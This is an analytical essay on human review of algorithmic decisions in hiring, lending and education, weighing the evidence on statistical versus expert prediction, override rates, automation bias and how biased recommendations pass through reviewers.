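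Later reviews covered far more studies and found a modest advantage for formulas. Grove and colleagues (2000) examined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that statistical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Experts often did as well as the formula but clearly beat it in at most 16 per cent of the studies. They did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found a 13 per cent advantage for statistical methods in their most stringent sample.

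In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout generalize this record into a rule that, given the same evidence, a formula makes predictions about people at least as reliably as an expert does. Defenders of human review expect the reviewer to have more evidence than the formula, in which case the rule would not apply. But it does apply to a recruiter who overrides the software's ranking after rereading the same CV the software processed.

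### Why simple formulas do so well

Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) showed that a formula can predict better than human judges even when its weights are not statistically chosen. Dawes compared ways of predicting how teaching staff would later rate 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with statistically chosen weights for three facts (an entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college) reached 0.38. A formula that weighted the three facts equally reached 0.48.

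The comparison is a little unfair to the committee. Dawes could use the committee's scores for only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed. The committee had also admitted all 111, so the comparison leaves out the applicants it thought weakest, whom its scores had helped it reject.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing which facts matter and at recording them, but bad at combining them. He cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula built from the recorded features did.

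Researchers have also built formulas that imitate an expert, by finding the weights that best reproduce his judgements. Dawes reports that such a formula usually predicts outcomes better than the expert it copies, presumably because it applies his policy without his lapses. In the one published exception he knew of, 43 loan officers tried to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly on average, against 72 per cent for the formulas that imitated them. Another researcher rescaled the financial ratios and found that 72 per cent of the formulas then beat their loan officers. The dispute is over a couple of percentage points, so on this evidence the choice would make little difference to a lender's accuracy, and the formula is cheaper.

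### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception, in which someone knows for certain a fact that is too rare for the formula to have included but that practically settles the question. For example, if a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the formula.

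Reviewers sometimes find facts that the algorithm did not take into account. A loan officer may discover that the credit file has mixed up two people with the same name. A hospital stay that led to missed payments is a less clear case, because an officer who excuses them is replacing the scorecard's estimate with her own.

People who accept the broken-leg exception still worry that reviewers will apply it too often. If all errors count the same, overrides help when they are right more than half the time. A reviewer who overrides once a month because of a documented error in the file will probably meet that standard. One who overrides every tenth case because of a good conversation may not, even though each conversation seemed decisive at the time.

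### Managers who overruled a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines what happens when managers can overrule a score in their ordinary work. The researchers obtained records from a company that sells job tests to employers. Its 15 client firms were all hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry, marking standardised tests or answering calls. Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes on an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm marked 48 per cent green (high potential), 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the colour but didn't require them to follow it.

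The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median worker who left had stayed 99 days, and the firms had paid for several weeks of training in that time. Locations adopted the test at different times, which let the researchers separate its effect from general trends. Across about 266,000 hires, a third of them made after testing began, the test lengthened job tenure by just over 25 per cent and raised the chance of a worker staying a full year by 7.5 percentage points. Managers used the test alongside their own judgement, so these gains don't show what the test would have achieved alone.

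To measure how often managers went against the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted the better-scoring applicants whom each hire had displaced:

exception count = (yellows hired × greens not hired) + (reds hired × greens and yellows not hired)

They divided this count by the highest count possible with the same applicants and number of jobs. Suppose a manager has five green, three yellow and two red applicants for three jobs, and she hires two greens and a yellow. She hired the yellow over three greens, so the count is 3. The count would have been highest if she had hired both reds and one yellow. She would have hired each red over five greens and two yellows, and the yellow over five greens, which makes 7 + 7 + 5 = 19. Her exception rate is 3/19, or about 16 per cent.

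The average exception rate across groups of applicants was 22 per cent. Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers at the same location choosing from similar applicants. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, the people she hired left about 6 per cent sooner. That estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. The pattern across locations is stronger. The hiring test lengthened tenure by about 26 per cent at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 10 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation above average.

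### Why the authors infer mistakes or bias

A manager might hire an applicant rated yellow over one rated green because she knows something good about the yellow applicant, because she likes people who share her hobbies, or because she trusts a misleading interview. The managers who made the most of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. If better knowledge were the only reason for exceptions, their hires would have stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many exceptions come from bias or mistakes, though their data can't separate the two.

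The researchers tested several other possible explanations for the pattern. Their records showed who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow after every green had declined an offer would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers kept only the groups with at least as many greens as jobs, which covered 84 per cent of hires.

A manager might also have faced an unusually weak set of greens that month. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who started work there in a later month. If exceptions reflected real knowledge, the people hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, greens passed over for a red stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed roughly 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer,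 a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds over better-scoring applicants is therefore much firmer than the evidence against hiring yellows over greens.

None of the 15 firms abolished discretion, so the study doesn't show how hiring without it would have gone. The differences between managers also weren't randomly assigned. The study supports restricting the managers who make the most exceptions more strongly than it supports a ban on discretion. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work by Alexander Frankel, which finds that under some conditions a firm does best to cap the number of exceptions. They also suggest giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out.

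### Predicting how bank managers adjust ratings

Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, asked whether an algorithm could predict how bank staff change a score. Their data covered 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large American commercial bank between 2010 and 2018. The bank's scorecard gave each customer a preliminary rating from 1 (safe) to 15 (risky), and a manager then set the final one. Managers changed 16,923 of the ratings, or 45 per cent, making 10,576 riskier and 6,347 safer.

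The researchers trained several models to predict the final rating from the scorecard's rating, the customer's accounts and industry, and the bank's recorded opinions about matters such as the quality of the customer's management. The best model, a random forest that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, matched the manager's rating 95.9 per cent of the time. The argument is that if a model can predict an adjustment from data the bank already holds, the manager has probably added little private information. Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that the bank could process loans faster and more cheaply, with very comparable results, if managers no longer did this task.

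The random forest predicted 95.9 per cent of managers' final ratings exactly. Always guessing 9, the most common final rating, would be right in 23.85 per cent of cases. Copying the scorecard's rating, a fairer comparison, would be right in 54.8 per cent. The random forest's success can't have come only from the ratings that managers left unchanged. It made 1,535 errors in all, and even if every one fell on a rating that a manager had changed, it would still have predicted 91 per cent of the changed ratings exactly.

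However, the model may have predicted ratings better because the same customers appeared repeatedly in the data. The bank rated each customer 8.5 times on average, and some more than 50 times. The researchers tested the model on ratings they had held back from training, but they don't mention keeping all of a customer's ratings in the same set. If they didn't, the model could have learned from one year's ratings that a manager distrusted a particular firm, identified the firm by its accounts and industry, and predicted the same distrust a year later. The manager's opinion would then count as predictable even if it came from private information. A test on customers who weren't in the training data would show whether repeated customers improved the predictions.

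Accuracy here also means agreement with the manager, whether or not the manager was right. The data included only 359 defaults, and Harding and Vasconcelos set them aside, so the study can't show whether the adjustments improved on the scorecard. If they did, the bank should not simply revert to the scorecard, even if every adjustment was predictable. It might instead use the new model, which would reproduce whatever the managers did well. Someone would still have to judge a borrower's management and enter the opinion, which is the part of the work Dawes thought people do well.

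### Objections

One objection to the hiring study is that it judged managers mainly on how long their hires stayed, which is only one thing an employer wants. The vendor had designed its test largely to predict length of stay, and managers who overrode it may have been looking for faster workers instead. Hoffman and colleagues could check this for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms, using the number of tasks each completed per hour. Managers who made more exceptions didn't hire noticeably faster workers, and the estimates rule out all but a very small gain. But the test's colour ratings didn't predict speed either, so an employer who cared mostly about output would have had little reason to follow them.

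The authors warn against applying the result to every job. The employees in the study worked alone on a single task, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. Someone choosing an engineer for her own team may learn more from an interview, and she will later see how well the engineer performs.

A bank may have aims that a default score leaves out, such as lending to minority-owned businesses. It doesn't have to rely on each loan officer to pursue them case by case, because it could write them into its lending criteria, where they would apply to everyone.

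Limits on discretion may also create a legal problem. If a bank forbids nearly all overrides, its reviewers may lack the authority that meaningful human involvement requires, and its decisions could then legally count as automated.

Selective labels weaken the evidence on both sides, because the decision determines which outcomes are observed. A bank, for example, sees repayment only on the loans it makes. Banning low-side overrides, in which a reviewer approves an applicant who scores below the cut-off, would make this worse in lending because the bank would no longer get repayment records for those applicants.

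Finally, a score that worked on past cases can fail on new ones. Dawes notes that a formula with fitted weights needs about 15 or 20 cases for each fact it uses before it predicts new cases better than equal weights do. A scorecard built on 2,000 accounts should have enough, but a hiring model built on a few dozen employees may not. Even a large sample can go out of date. A loan officer may hear in March that the town's main employer is closing, long before the defaults appear in the bank's records. This is a strong reason to listen to her, but not necessarily to rely on her overriding individual scores. The closure affects every applicant who worked there, and the bank can change its criteria for all of them, including those reviewed by a colleague who hasn't heard the news.

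## The case that review as practised does not protect people

Limits on overrides make sense only if the software is good. Other critics worry that organisations adopt bad software because a member of staff will check each result. They argue that this check often makes the software acceptable without making it safe. If so, the organisation can answer objections to automated decisions, but borrowers, applicants and students are no better off.

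### Green's survey

The fullest version of this argument, Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), is about government use of algorithms. It surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that an official keeps discretion over the result, and ten of those deal with risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight. Green notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government.

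Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Reviewers need authority to override the algorithm, but American judges have it, and the studies he cites found that they often used it to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Reviewers are also supposed to understand the system, yet in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. They should also weigh all the relevant information, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Green complained that none of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight. The ICO's draft and California's regulations now come closer to a definition, but they call for largely the same things.

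Green thinks the task itself is difficult. An organisation usually adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. This argument is weaker when the reviewer has information the software lacks, and Green himself cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

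Green's second objection is that a reviewer who can't protect people still makes the system look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that can't change any sentence is useless, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some. An employer comes close to the same contradiction if it tells candidates that the software makes no difference to who is hired, then tells its board that the software has improved hiring.

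### Nine jobs for one reviewer

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price trace the problem to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker adds a person because people handle unusual cases well and software handles them badly. But the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. For example, a reviewer can lose the skill she needs because the software does most of the work.

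Lawmakers also rarely say what role the human reviewer should play. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles, shown here with examples from lending, hiring and universities.

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrective | A loan officer notices that the credit file belongs to someone else |
| Resilience | A recruiter takes over when the ranking software breaks down |
| Justificatory | A misconduct panel gives a student its reasons |
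| Dignitary | A refused borrower deals with a person |
| Accountability | A named officer answers for the decision |
| Stand-in | A signature serves as proof that somebody checked |
| Friction | A second look slows a run of automatic refusals |
| Warm body | The bank keeps a job that software could do |
| Interface | A clerk explains the system to applicants |

One person often fills several of these roles, which can conflict, and some of them have nothing to do with accuracy. A loan officer can't slow down doubtful refusals if the bank also expects her to clear the queue by five o'clock. An integrity officer who will be blamed if a cheating student goes free has a reason to uphold weak flags, which makes her worse at correcting errors. Even within the corrective role, Crootof and colleagues warn that too much tailoring to individual circumstances sacrifices the consistency that made the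 software attractive.

### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The self-driving software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and running it had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

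Green found the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and the software companies blamed the operators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that failures are often outside the reviewer's control and warns lawmakers against scapegoating reviewers.

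Elish limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. She expects crumple zones to form after highly publicised accidents. With the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the facts emerged slowly and the manufacturer was blamed. A wrongly refused loan rarely makes the news, so a loan officer is more likely to be blamed by her bank than by the public. The bank's blame may be lopsided, because wrong refusals stay hidden while a default can be traced to the officer who approved the loan. An officer who understands this has good reason to agree with every recommended refusal.

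### An experiment with adjustable recommendations

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether being able to change a recommendation affects people's willingness to use it and the accuracy of their decisions. They recruited 292 people in Switzerland in autumn 2021, with an average age of 24. Just over half were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university.

Each participant predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students in a national maths test. A short profile gave nine facts about each student, such as their race, favourite subject and family's socio-economic status. Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had picked human estimates that fell within two percentiles of the model's. They told participants that both sources were wrong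 by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, but never told them how accurate their own predictions were. Everyone earned 5 Swiss francs, plus up to 15 more depending on the accuracy of one randomly chosen prediction.

The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to a delegation group, in which the estimate became the participant's answer. The other 184, the human-in-the-loop group, saw the estimate already filled in and could keep or change it. The researchers overrode this group's choice of source 40 per cent of the time to test whether people were better at reviewing a source they had picked, and found that they were not.

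In the delegation group, participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Those who could adjust the model's estimate chose it 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their answers. But their answers were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, against 17.4 in the delegation group.

Participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not simply rubber-stamping them. They changed the model's estimates as often as the human ones, but by slightly smaller amounts, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as a sign of automation bias.

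The researchers then looked at the worst quarter of the estimates, which were at least 26 percentiles out. Participants changed 60 per cent of these, compared with 64 per cent of the rest. When they made a change, they moved the worst estimates by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake".

That conclusion needs some care. Participants saw only the facts the model had already used. If a student did far better than her profile suggested, there may have been nothing in the profile to reveal it, so nobody could have known which estimates were badly wrong. The experiment is a fair test of a recruiter who rereads the CV that the software has processed. It says much less about a loan officer who has phoned the applicant's employer. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova themselves say that the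 result is likely to depend on the reviewer's expertise and on what she can find out. The loss of accuracy was also small, at 0.6 of a percentile. (The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since run an experiment on lending and hiring decisions themselves.)

These results give Green's second objection some support, because the power to intervene made people more willing to use the model and more confident in answers that were slightly worse. But both sources were equally good, so choosing the model did no harm in itself. The participants were also using a recommendation themselves, not deciding whether to buy the software, as a manager would, or whether to trust it, as an applicant would.

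### Would people be safer without the reviewer?

A failed review doesn't show that the software would do better alone. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, using mailboxes that many of them didn't check, and began seizing the tax refunds and wages of those who didn't reply. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not account for the whole gap, but the 44 per cent error rate doesn't show that Michigan should have done without reviewers.

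The Swiss result suggests the opposite, and the quality of the software probably explains much of the difference. Even random overrides would mostly fix errors when 93 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. But if the software is about as good as the available facts allow, a reviewer with only the same facts will struggle to improve on it. Green would also keep reviewers in some cases. He would let trustworthy software decide cases that need little discretion, and have people decide without software where it is poor and discretion matters.

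Defenders can also argue that a hearing has value regardless of accuracy. Crootof and colleagues accept this as a valid reason to include a person, and cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But they add that a reviewer may make a decision appear more legitimate even if her explanation is inaccurate, which is also Green's concern.

### Testing the review first

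Green would instead require the institution to justify the software before using it. A government agency would write a report explaining why an algorithm suits the decision at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned however accurate the software. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to test people working with the software, first members of the public and then practitioners. It would assume that oversight didn't work until the tests showed otherwise. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. After adopting the software, the agency would keep tracking overrides.

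People would still have to design these tests, interpret them and vote on the report, and a busy council could approve reports as automatically as a clerk approves refusals. However, the council's job seems easier, because it would judge a system once, using measured error rates, while a clerk judges thousands of cases without learning which recommendations were wrong. Green reports no trial of his proposal.

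It is also harder to apply to a bank or an employer, which has no council to answer to. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, suggested making randomised trials of oversight part of the checks that high-risk systems must pass before use. A lender could run such a trial on old applications, but it would not know whether the people it had rejected would have repaid.

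### Telling thought from habit

A reviewer who agrees with nearly every recommendation may have considered every case or none. The most direct way to find out is to plant errors among the recommendations. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar laboratory test, in which people judging defendants were given incorrect advice from a supposed AI system and the advice affected their judgements. A bank could test its reviewers with invented applicants, and a university could use an essay whose high similarity index comes entirely from properly referenced quotations.

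The test has to include correct recommendations too, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Suppose a bank gives each of two loan officers, Asha and Tom, 20 files with a wrong recommendation and 80 with a right one. Asha overrides 15 of the wrong ones and 4 of the right ones. Tom overrides 1 of the wrong ones and 4 of the right ones, or 5 per cent of each, so he is no more likely to override a recommendation when it is wrong than when it is right.

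This might not show in their ordinary work. If the software is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 real cases and both officers behave as they did in the test, Asha will override 15 wrong recommendations and 49 right ones, while Tom will override 1 wrong recommendation and 49 right ones. Her adherence will be 93.6 per cent and his will be 95 per cent. Asha's overrides will also create more errors than they fix, so her good test result does not prove that they help.

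Planted errors are a useful test of reviewers only if they resemble the software's real mistakes. Even then, reviewers may be more alert than usual if they suspect a test or if as many as one file in five is wrong.

Time per case is easier to collect but is weaker evidence of careful review. A marker who upholds a flag on a 4,000-word essay after 20 seconds hasn't read it, but one who takes 20 minutes may have read it carefully or been interrupted by a long phone call. It is more informative to check whether she takes longer when the evidence conflicts with the score, and whether she opened the student's drafts.

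A bank can also use override records to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who should be nearly identical. If an officer approves almost everyone who scores 192 and almost nobody who scores 190, she is probably following the recommendation rather than judging the applications herself, unless the bank's rules tell her to treat the two groups differently. But if a bank requires written reasons only for overrides, agreeing is quicker. The bank could also require reasons for a random sample of agreements, which would show how officers reach them and reduce the incentive to agree.

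## Do reviewers follow the recommendation, and does its bias pass through them?

Reviewers can disagree with software often and still pass on some of its bias. In two recent experiments, biased recommendations pushed people's choices in the direction of the bias. In the first, personnel and banking staff mostly ignored the software's grades, which seems to support those who want to limit discretion because they fear that reviewers reject good recommendations. In the second, volunteers screening CVs largely copied the software's racial preferences, which seems to support critics of human review who fear that reviewers accept bad recommendations.

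### Professionals choosing between two applicants

The first experiment, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for doing a job. Each also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and decided how much to send back. Everyone did both tasks before anyone judged them, so the researchers avoided the problem of selective labels: they knew how all the applicants had performed, including those nobody would pick.

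The researchers then trained software to predict the results. The "generic" version used six facts about each applicant: age, education, income, gender, nationality and an "interview score" from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The generic version gave men much better grades than women, and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians.

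That summer, 1,411 professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. HR staff picked people to do the sums, and bank staff picked people to lend to. The fair software was given to 474 of them and the generic software to 477, while the other 460 had no recommendation. Those with software saw a grade for each fact about an applicant, from two minuses to two pluses, and an overall grade. The researchers told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how one of the applicants that person chose had performed.

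Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. If some choices followed the software and the rest were random, only 10 per cent would have followed it, because 10 + 90/2 = 55. The professionals also followed the fair software no more than the generic one.

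The reviewers didn't have a better method of their own. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, compares the applicants the reviewers chose with those the software would have chosen.

| | Bank staff: average points repaid | HR staff: average sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 109.1 | 59.1 |
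| Generic software, staff's own choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic software, always followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair software, staff's own choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair software, always followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without recommendations, the professionals did no better than chance, and giving them the software's recommendations made no real difference. Always following the software would have produced better results, though the figures in the table are probably too favorable to it, because the researchers trained it on the same pool of applicants the professionals judged and didn't keep a separate group for a final test.

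The professionals also had little incentive to choose well. An HR manager earned 4 points for every sum her chosen applicant completed. Always following the generic software would have earned her about 20 more points, or 84 cents, and always following the fair software would have earned her about 22 cents more. For bank staff, the gains would have been 43 cents with the generic version and 33 cents with the fair one. These are small sums for people who mostly had above-average incomes, and they got no feedback on their choices during the task.

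### How some of the bias got through

Although the professionals followed the software only a little, its bias still affected their choices, most clearly on nationality. Professionals using the generic software chose Italians less often than those with no software did. This effect remained after the researchers accounted for other differences between applicants.

The result for gender is less clear. Without software, the professionals slightly favoured women, although 51 per cent had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. According to the conference paper, this preference for women disappeared with the fair software and became a preference for men with the generic software. In the longer report, Gaudeul and colleagues describe the gender grades as only marginally influential, and the shift against women appears among male professionals but is weaker among female ones. The safer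 conclusion is that the generic software reduced the preference for women and may have reversed it among male professionals.

It may seem odd that people could pass on the bias of software they hardly followed, but a little following is enough. Suppose that a company's recruiters decide between a man and a woman 1,000 times. Left to themselves, they choose the man 480 times. The company then gives them software that recommends the man 900 times. They follow it in one pair out of ten and decide the other nine as before. They now choose

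(100 × 0.90) + (900 × 0.48) = 90 + 432 = 522 men.

The recruiters agree with the software in about 54 per cent of pairs, little more than chance. They block most of its bias, since the software alone would have chosen 900 men. But women's share of the jobs has still fallen from slightly more than half to slightly less than half.

If *h* is the rate at which reviewers choose a group on their own, *a* is the rate at which the software recommends it, and *s* is the share of decisions in which they follow the software, the new rate is

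(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *a*.

So under these assumptions, the reviewers pass on the fraction *s* of the gap between their own rate and the software's. Real reviewers don't divide their cases so neatly into those where they follow the software and those where they ignore it, but the formula shows why a low *s* reduces a bias without removing it.

The recruiters in the example disagreed with the software in 46 per cent of cases, so a regulator who saw that figure would be unlikely to accuse them of rubber-stamping. The regulator would have to compare the recruiters' choices with and without the software to find its effect on women.

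Overseers in the study did not follow either the fair or the unfair version of the software very much. The EU Policy Lab's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), accurately reports that they were just as likely to follow the software whether or not it was programmed to be fair, but a reader could easily take this to mean that they followed both versions faithfully.

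### Were the professionals averse to algorithms?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion and not automation bias. But nobody in their experiment received the same recommendation from a human, so the results can't show aversion to algorithms in particular. The professionals may have ignored the grades because they distrusted advice in general or found the table of pluses and minuses confusing. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people changed human estimates as often as the model's.

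Follow-up interviews with thirteen of the professionals suggest more ordinary reasons for ignoring the software. They thought they could judge individual circumstances better than software, and they doubted its ability to rate something like an interview. They also complained that they had no feedback on its performance or their own. A manager who has never seen a system's track record isn't irrational to give its grades little weight, even if they turn out to be good.

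The researchers also describe something like selective adherence. They conclude that professionals overrode the fair software to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic software more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But people can agree more often with recommendations that match their preferences without following them selectively. For example, one manager might choose the German applicant 60 per cent of the time without software, and another 45 per cent. If software that recommends Germans raises both figures by five points, to 65 and 50, the first manager will agree with it more often than the second, even though it influenced them equally.

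The researchers could check for this because they had asked the professionals about their preferences before showing them any applicants. People who said they preferred Italians, or women, were more likely to choose them, but the effect of these preferences was about the same with the generic software, the fair software and no software at all. If the professionals had used recommendations mainly to support what they already wanted, their preferences should have mattered more when the recommendations matched those preferences, which on the whole didn't happen.

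A comparison by the professionals' own nationality is also inconclusive. The full report says in one passage that the generic software turned Italians against Italian applicants more than it did Germans, and in another that the software influenced Germans more. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on software selectively when it supported their beliefs. Selective reliance is therefore a reasonable idea, but their own data support it only weakly at best.

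The professionals' own accounts are weak evidence of how they used the software. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely than the others to have followed its recommendations. Although the researchers told each group whether its software took account of gender and nationality, the two groups rated their software as equally fair.

### Volunteers choosing three candidates from five

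Participants followed the recommendations far more often in the second experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 575 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and kept data from 528. They weren't professional recruiters, although many had some experience of hiring or managing people. Each received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and the amount didn't depend on their choices.

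Each participant screened CVs for four jobs, with four minutes per job to read a description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. For each job, four of the candidates were men with equally good work histories, which a separate group of volunteers had rated in advance. Two of these men were White, and the other two were both Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student or cultural associations. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant had therefore chosen either two White candidates and one from the other group, or the reverse.

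In the first trial, participants saw no recommendations. In the other three, they saw a green tick or a red cross for each candidate. The neutral recommendations had ticks for one White candidate and one from the other group. The severely biased ones had ticks for both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The moderately biased ones were based on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs, and favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time. Some participants instead saw moderately biased recommendations that favoured the other group to the same degree.

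Eight of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status, such as housekeeper or usher. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose two White candidates instead of one.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 0.75 | 0.70 |
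| Moderate bias towards the other group | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Without recommendations, participants choosing for high-status jobs were almost evenly split. Severely biased recommendations shifted their choices by about 40 percentage points toward whichever side the recommendations favored. The difference between 0.41 and 0.54 in the low-status column was not statistically significant.

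The formula from the earlier example allows a comparison between this result and the Joint Research Centre's. For high-status jobs, the participants' own rate was 0.49, and the severely biased recommendations favoured White candidates every time. To reach 0.90, participants would have had to follow the recommendations in about 81 per cent of trials and decide the rest as before. Severe bias in the other direction also gives 81 per cent. The equivalent figure for the professionals in Italy and Germany was 10 per cent. The comparison is rough, and the same calculation under moderate bias gives an impossible figure of slightly more than 100 per cent, but rounding can't explain the gap between 10 and 81 per cent.

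### What the 90 per cent refers to

Wilson and colleagues write in their abstract that people favoured the same group as the software "up to 90%" of the time. A press release from the University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, is less carefully worded. It says that in cases of severe bias choices "followed the AI picks around 90% of the time". Reports of the experiment often say simply that people follow AI 90 per cent of the time.

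The 90 per cent figure is the probability of choosing two candidates from the favoured race instead of one, under the most extreme recommendations, for high-status jobs. It isn't the share of recommendations that people followed, so it shouldn't be quoted as an adherence rate. Severely biased software ticked only two candidates, but participants had to choose three, so everyone had to take at least one candidate with a red cross. If 90 per cent of participants chose two ticked candidates and the rest chose one, about 63 per cent of all the people they chose had a tick. The maximum possible was 67 per cent, and someone who ignored the ticks would have averaged 50, so participants still followed the software closely.

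When the software's bias was moderate, participants favoured White candidates about as often as the software did, which Wilson and colleagues interpret as very close adherence. But matching totals don't prove that the decisions matched case by case. A recruiter and her software might each favour White candidates for 15 jobs out of 20, but not the same 15. Some of the comparisons behind these results also fell short of statistical significance, including the one between neutral recommendations and a moderate bias against White candidates for high-status jobs.

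The original 575 people completed 2,300 trials, but the researchers also left out a third of these. They dropped 345 (15 per cent) because the participant chose the unqualified candidate, which they took as a sign of not paying attention. They dropped another 429 because a mistake in the first wave had shown the wrong proportions of neutral and moderate recommendations. This left 1,526. Dropping careless responses is reasonable, but the software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so anyone who chose him was also disregarding its advice. Removing those trials may have somewhat overstated how often people followed the software. The second exclusion doesn't affect the results for severe recommendations.

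The trial without recommendations always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between it and the later trials. This doesn't seriously weaken the main finding, because the other three trials came in random order and the difference between neutral and severely biased recommendations is just as large.

The paper only weakly supports a second figure from the experiment, a 13 per cent drop in bias among participants who took an implicit association test before screening the CVs. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people connect, say, race with status. The press release reported the drop, and trade coverage such as HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* repeated it. In the paper, the order of the tasks did affect how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs, but the 13 per cent is a trend within that result, and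 none of the direct comparisons between specific groups was significant. The order effect also covered all the trials together, including those without recommendations, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist biased software.

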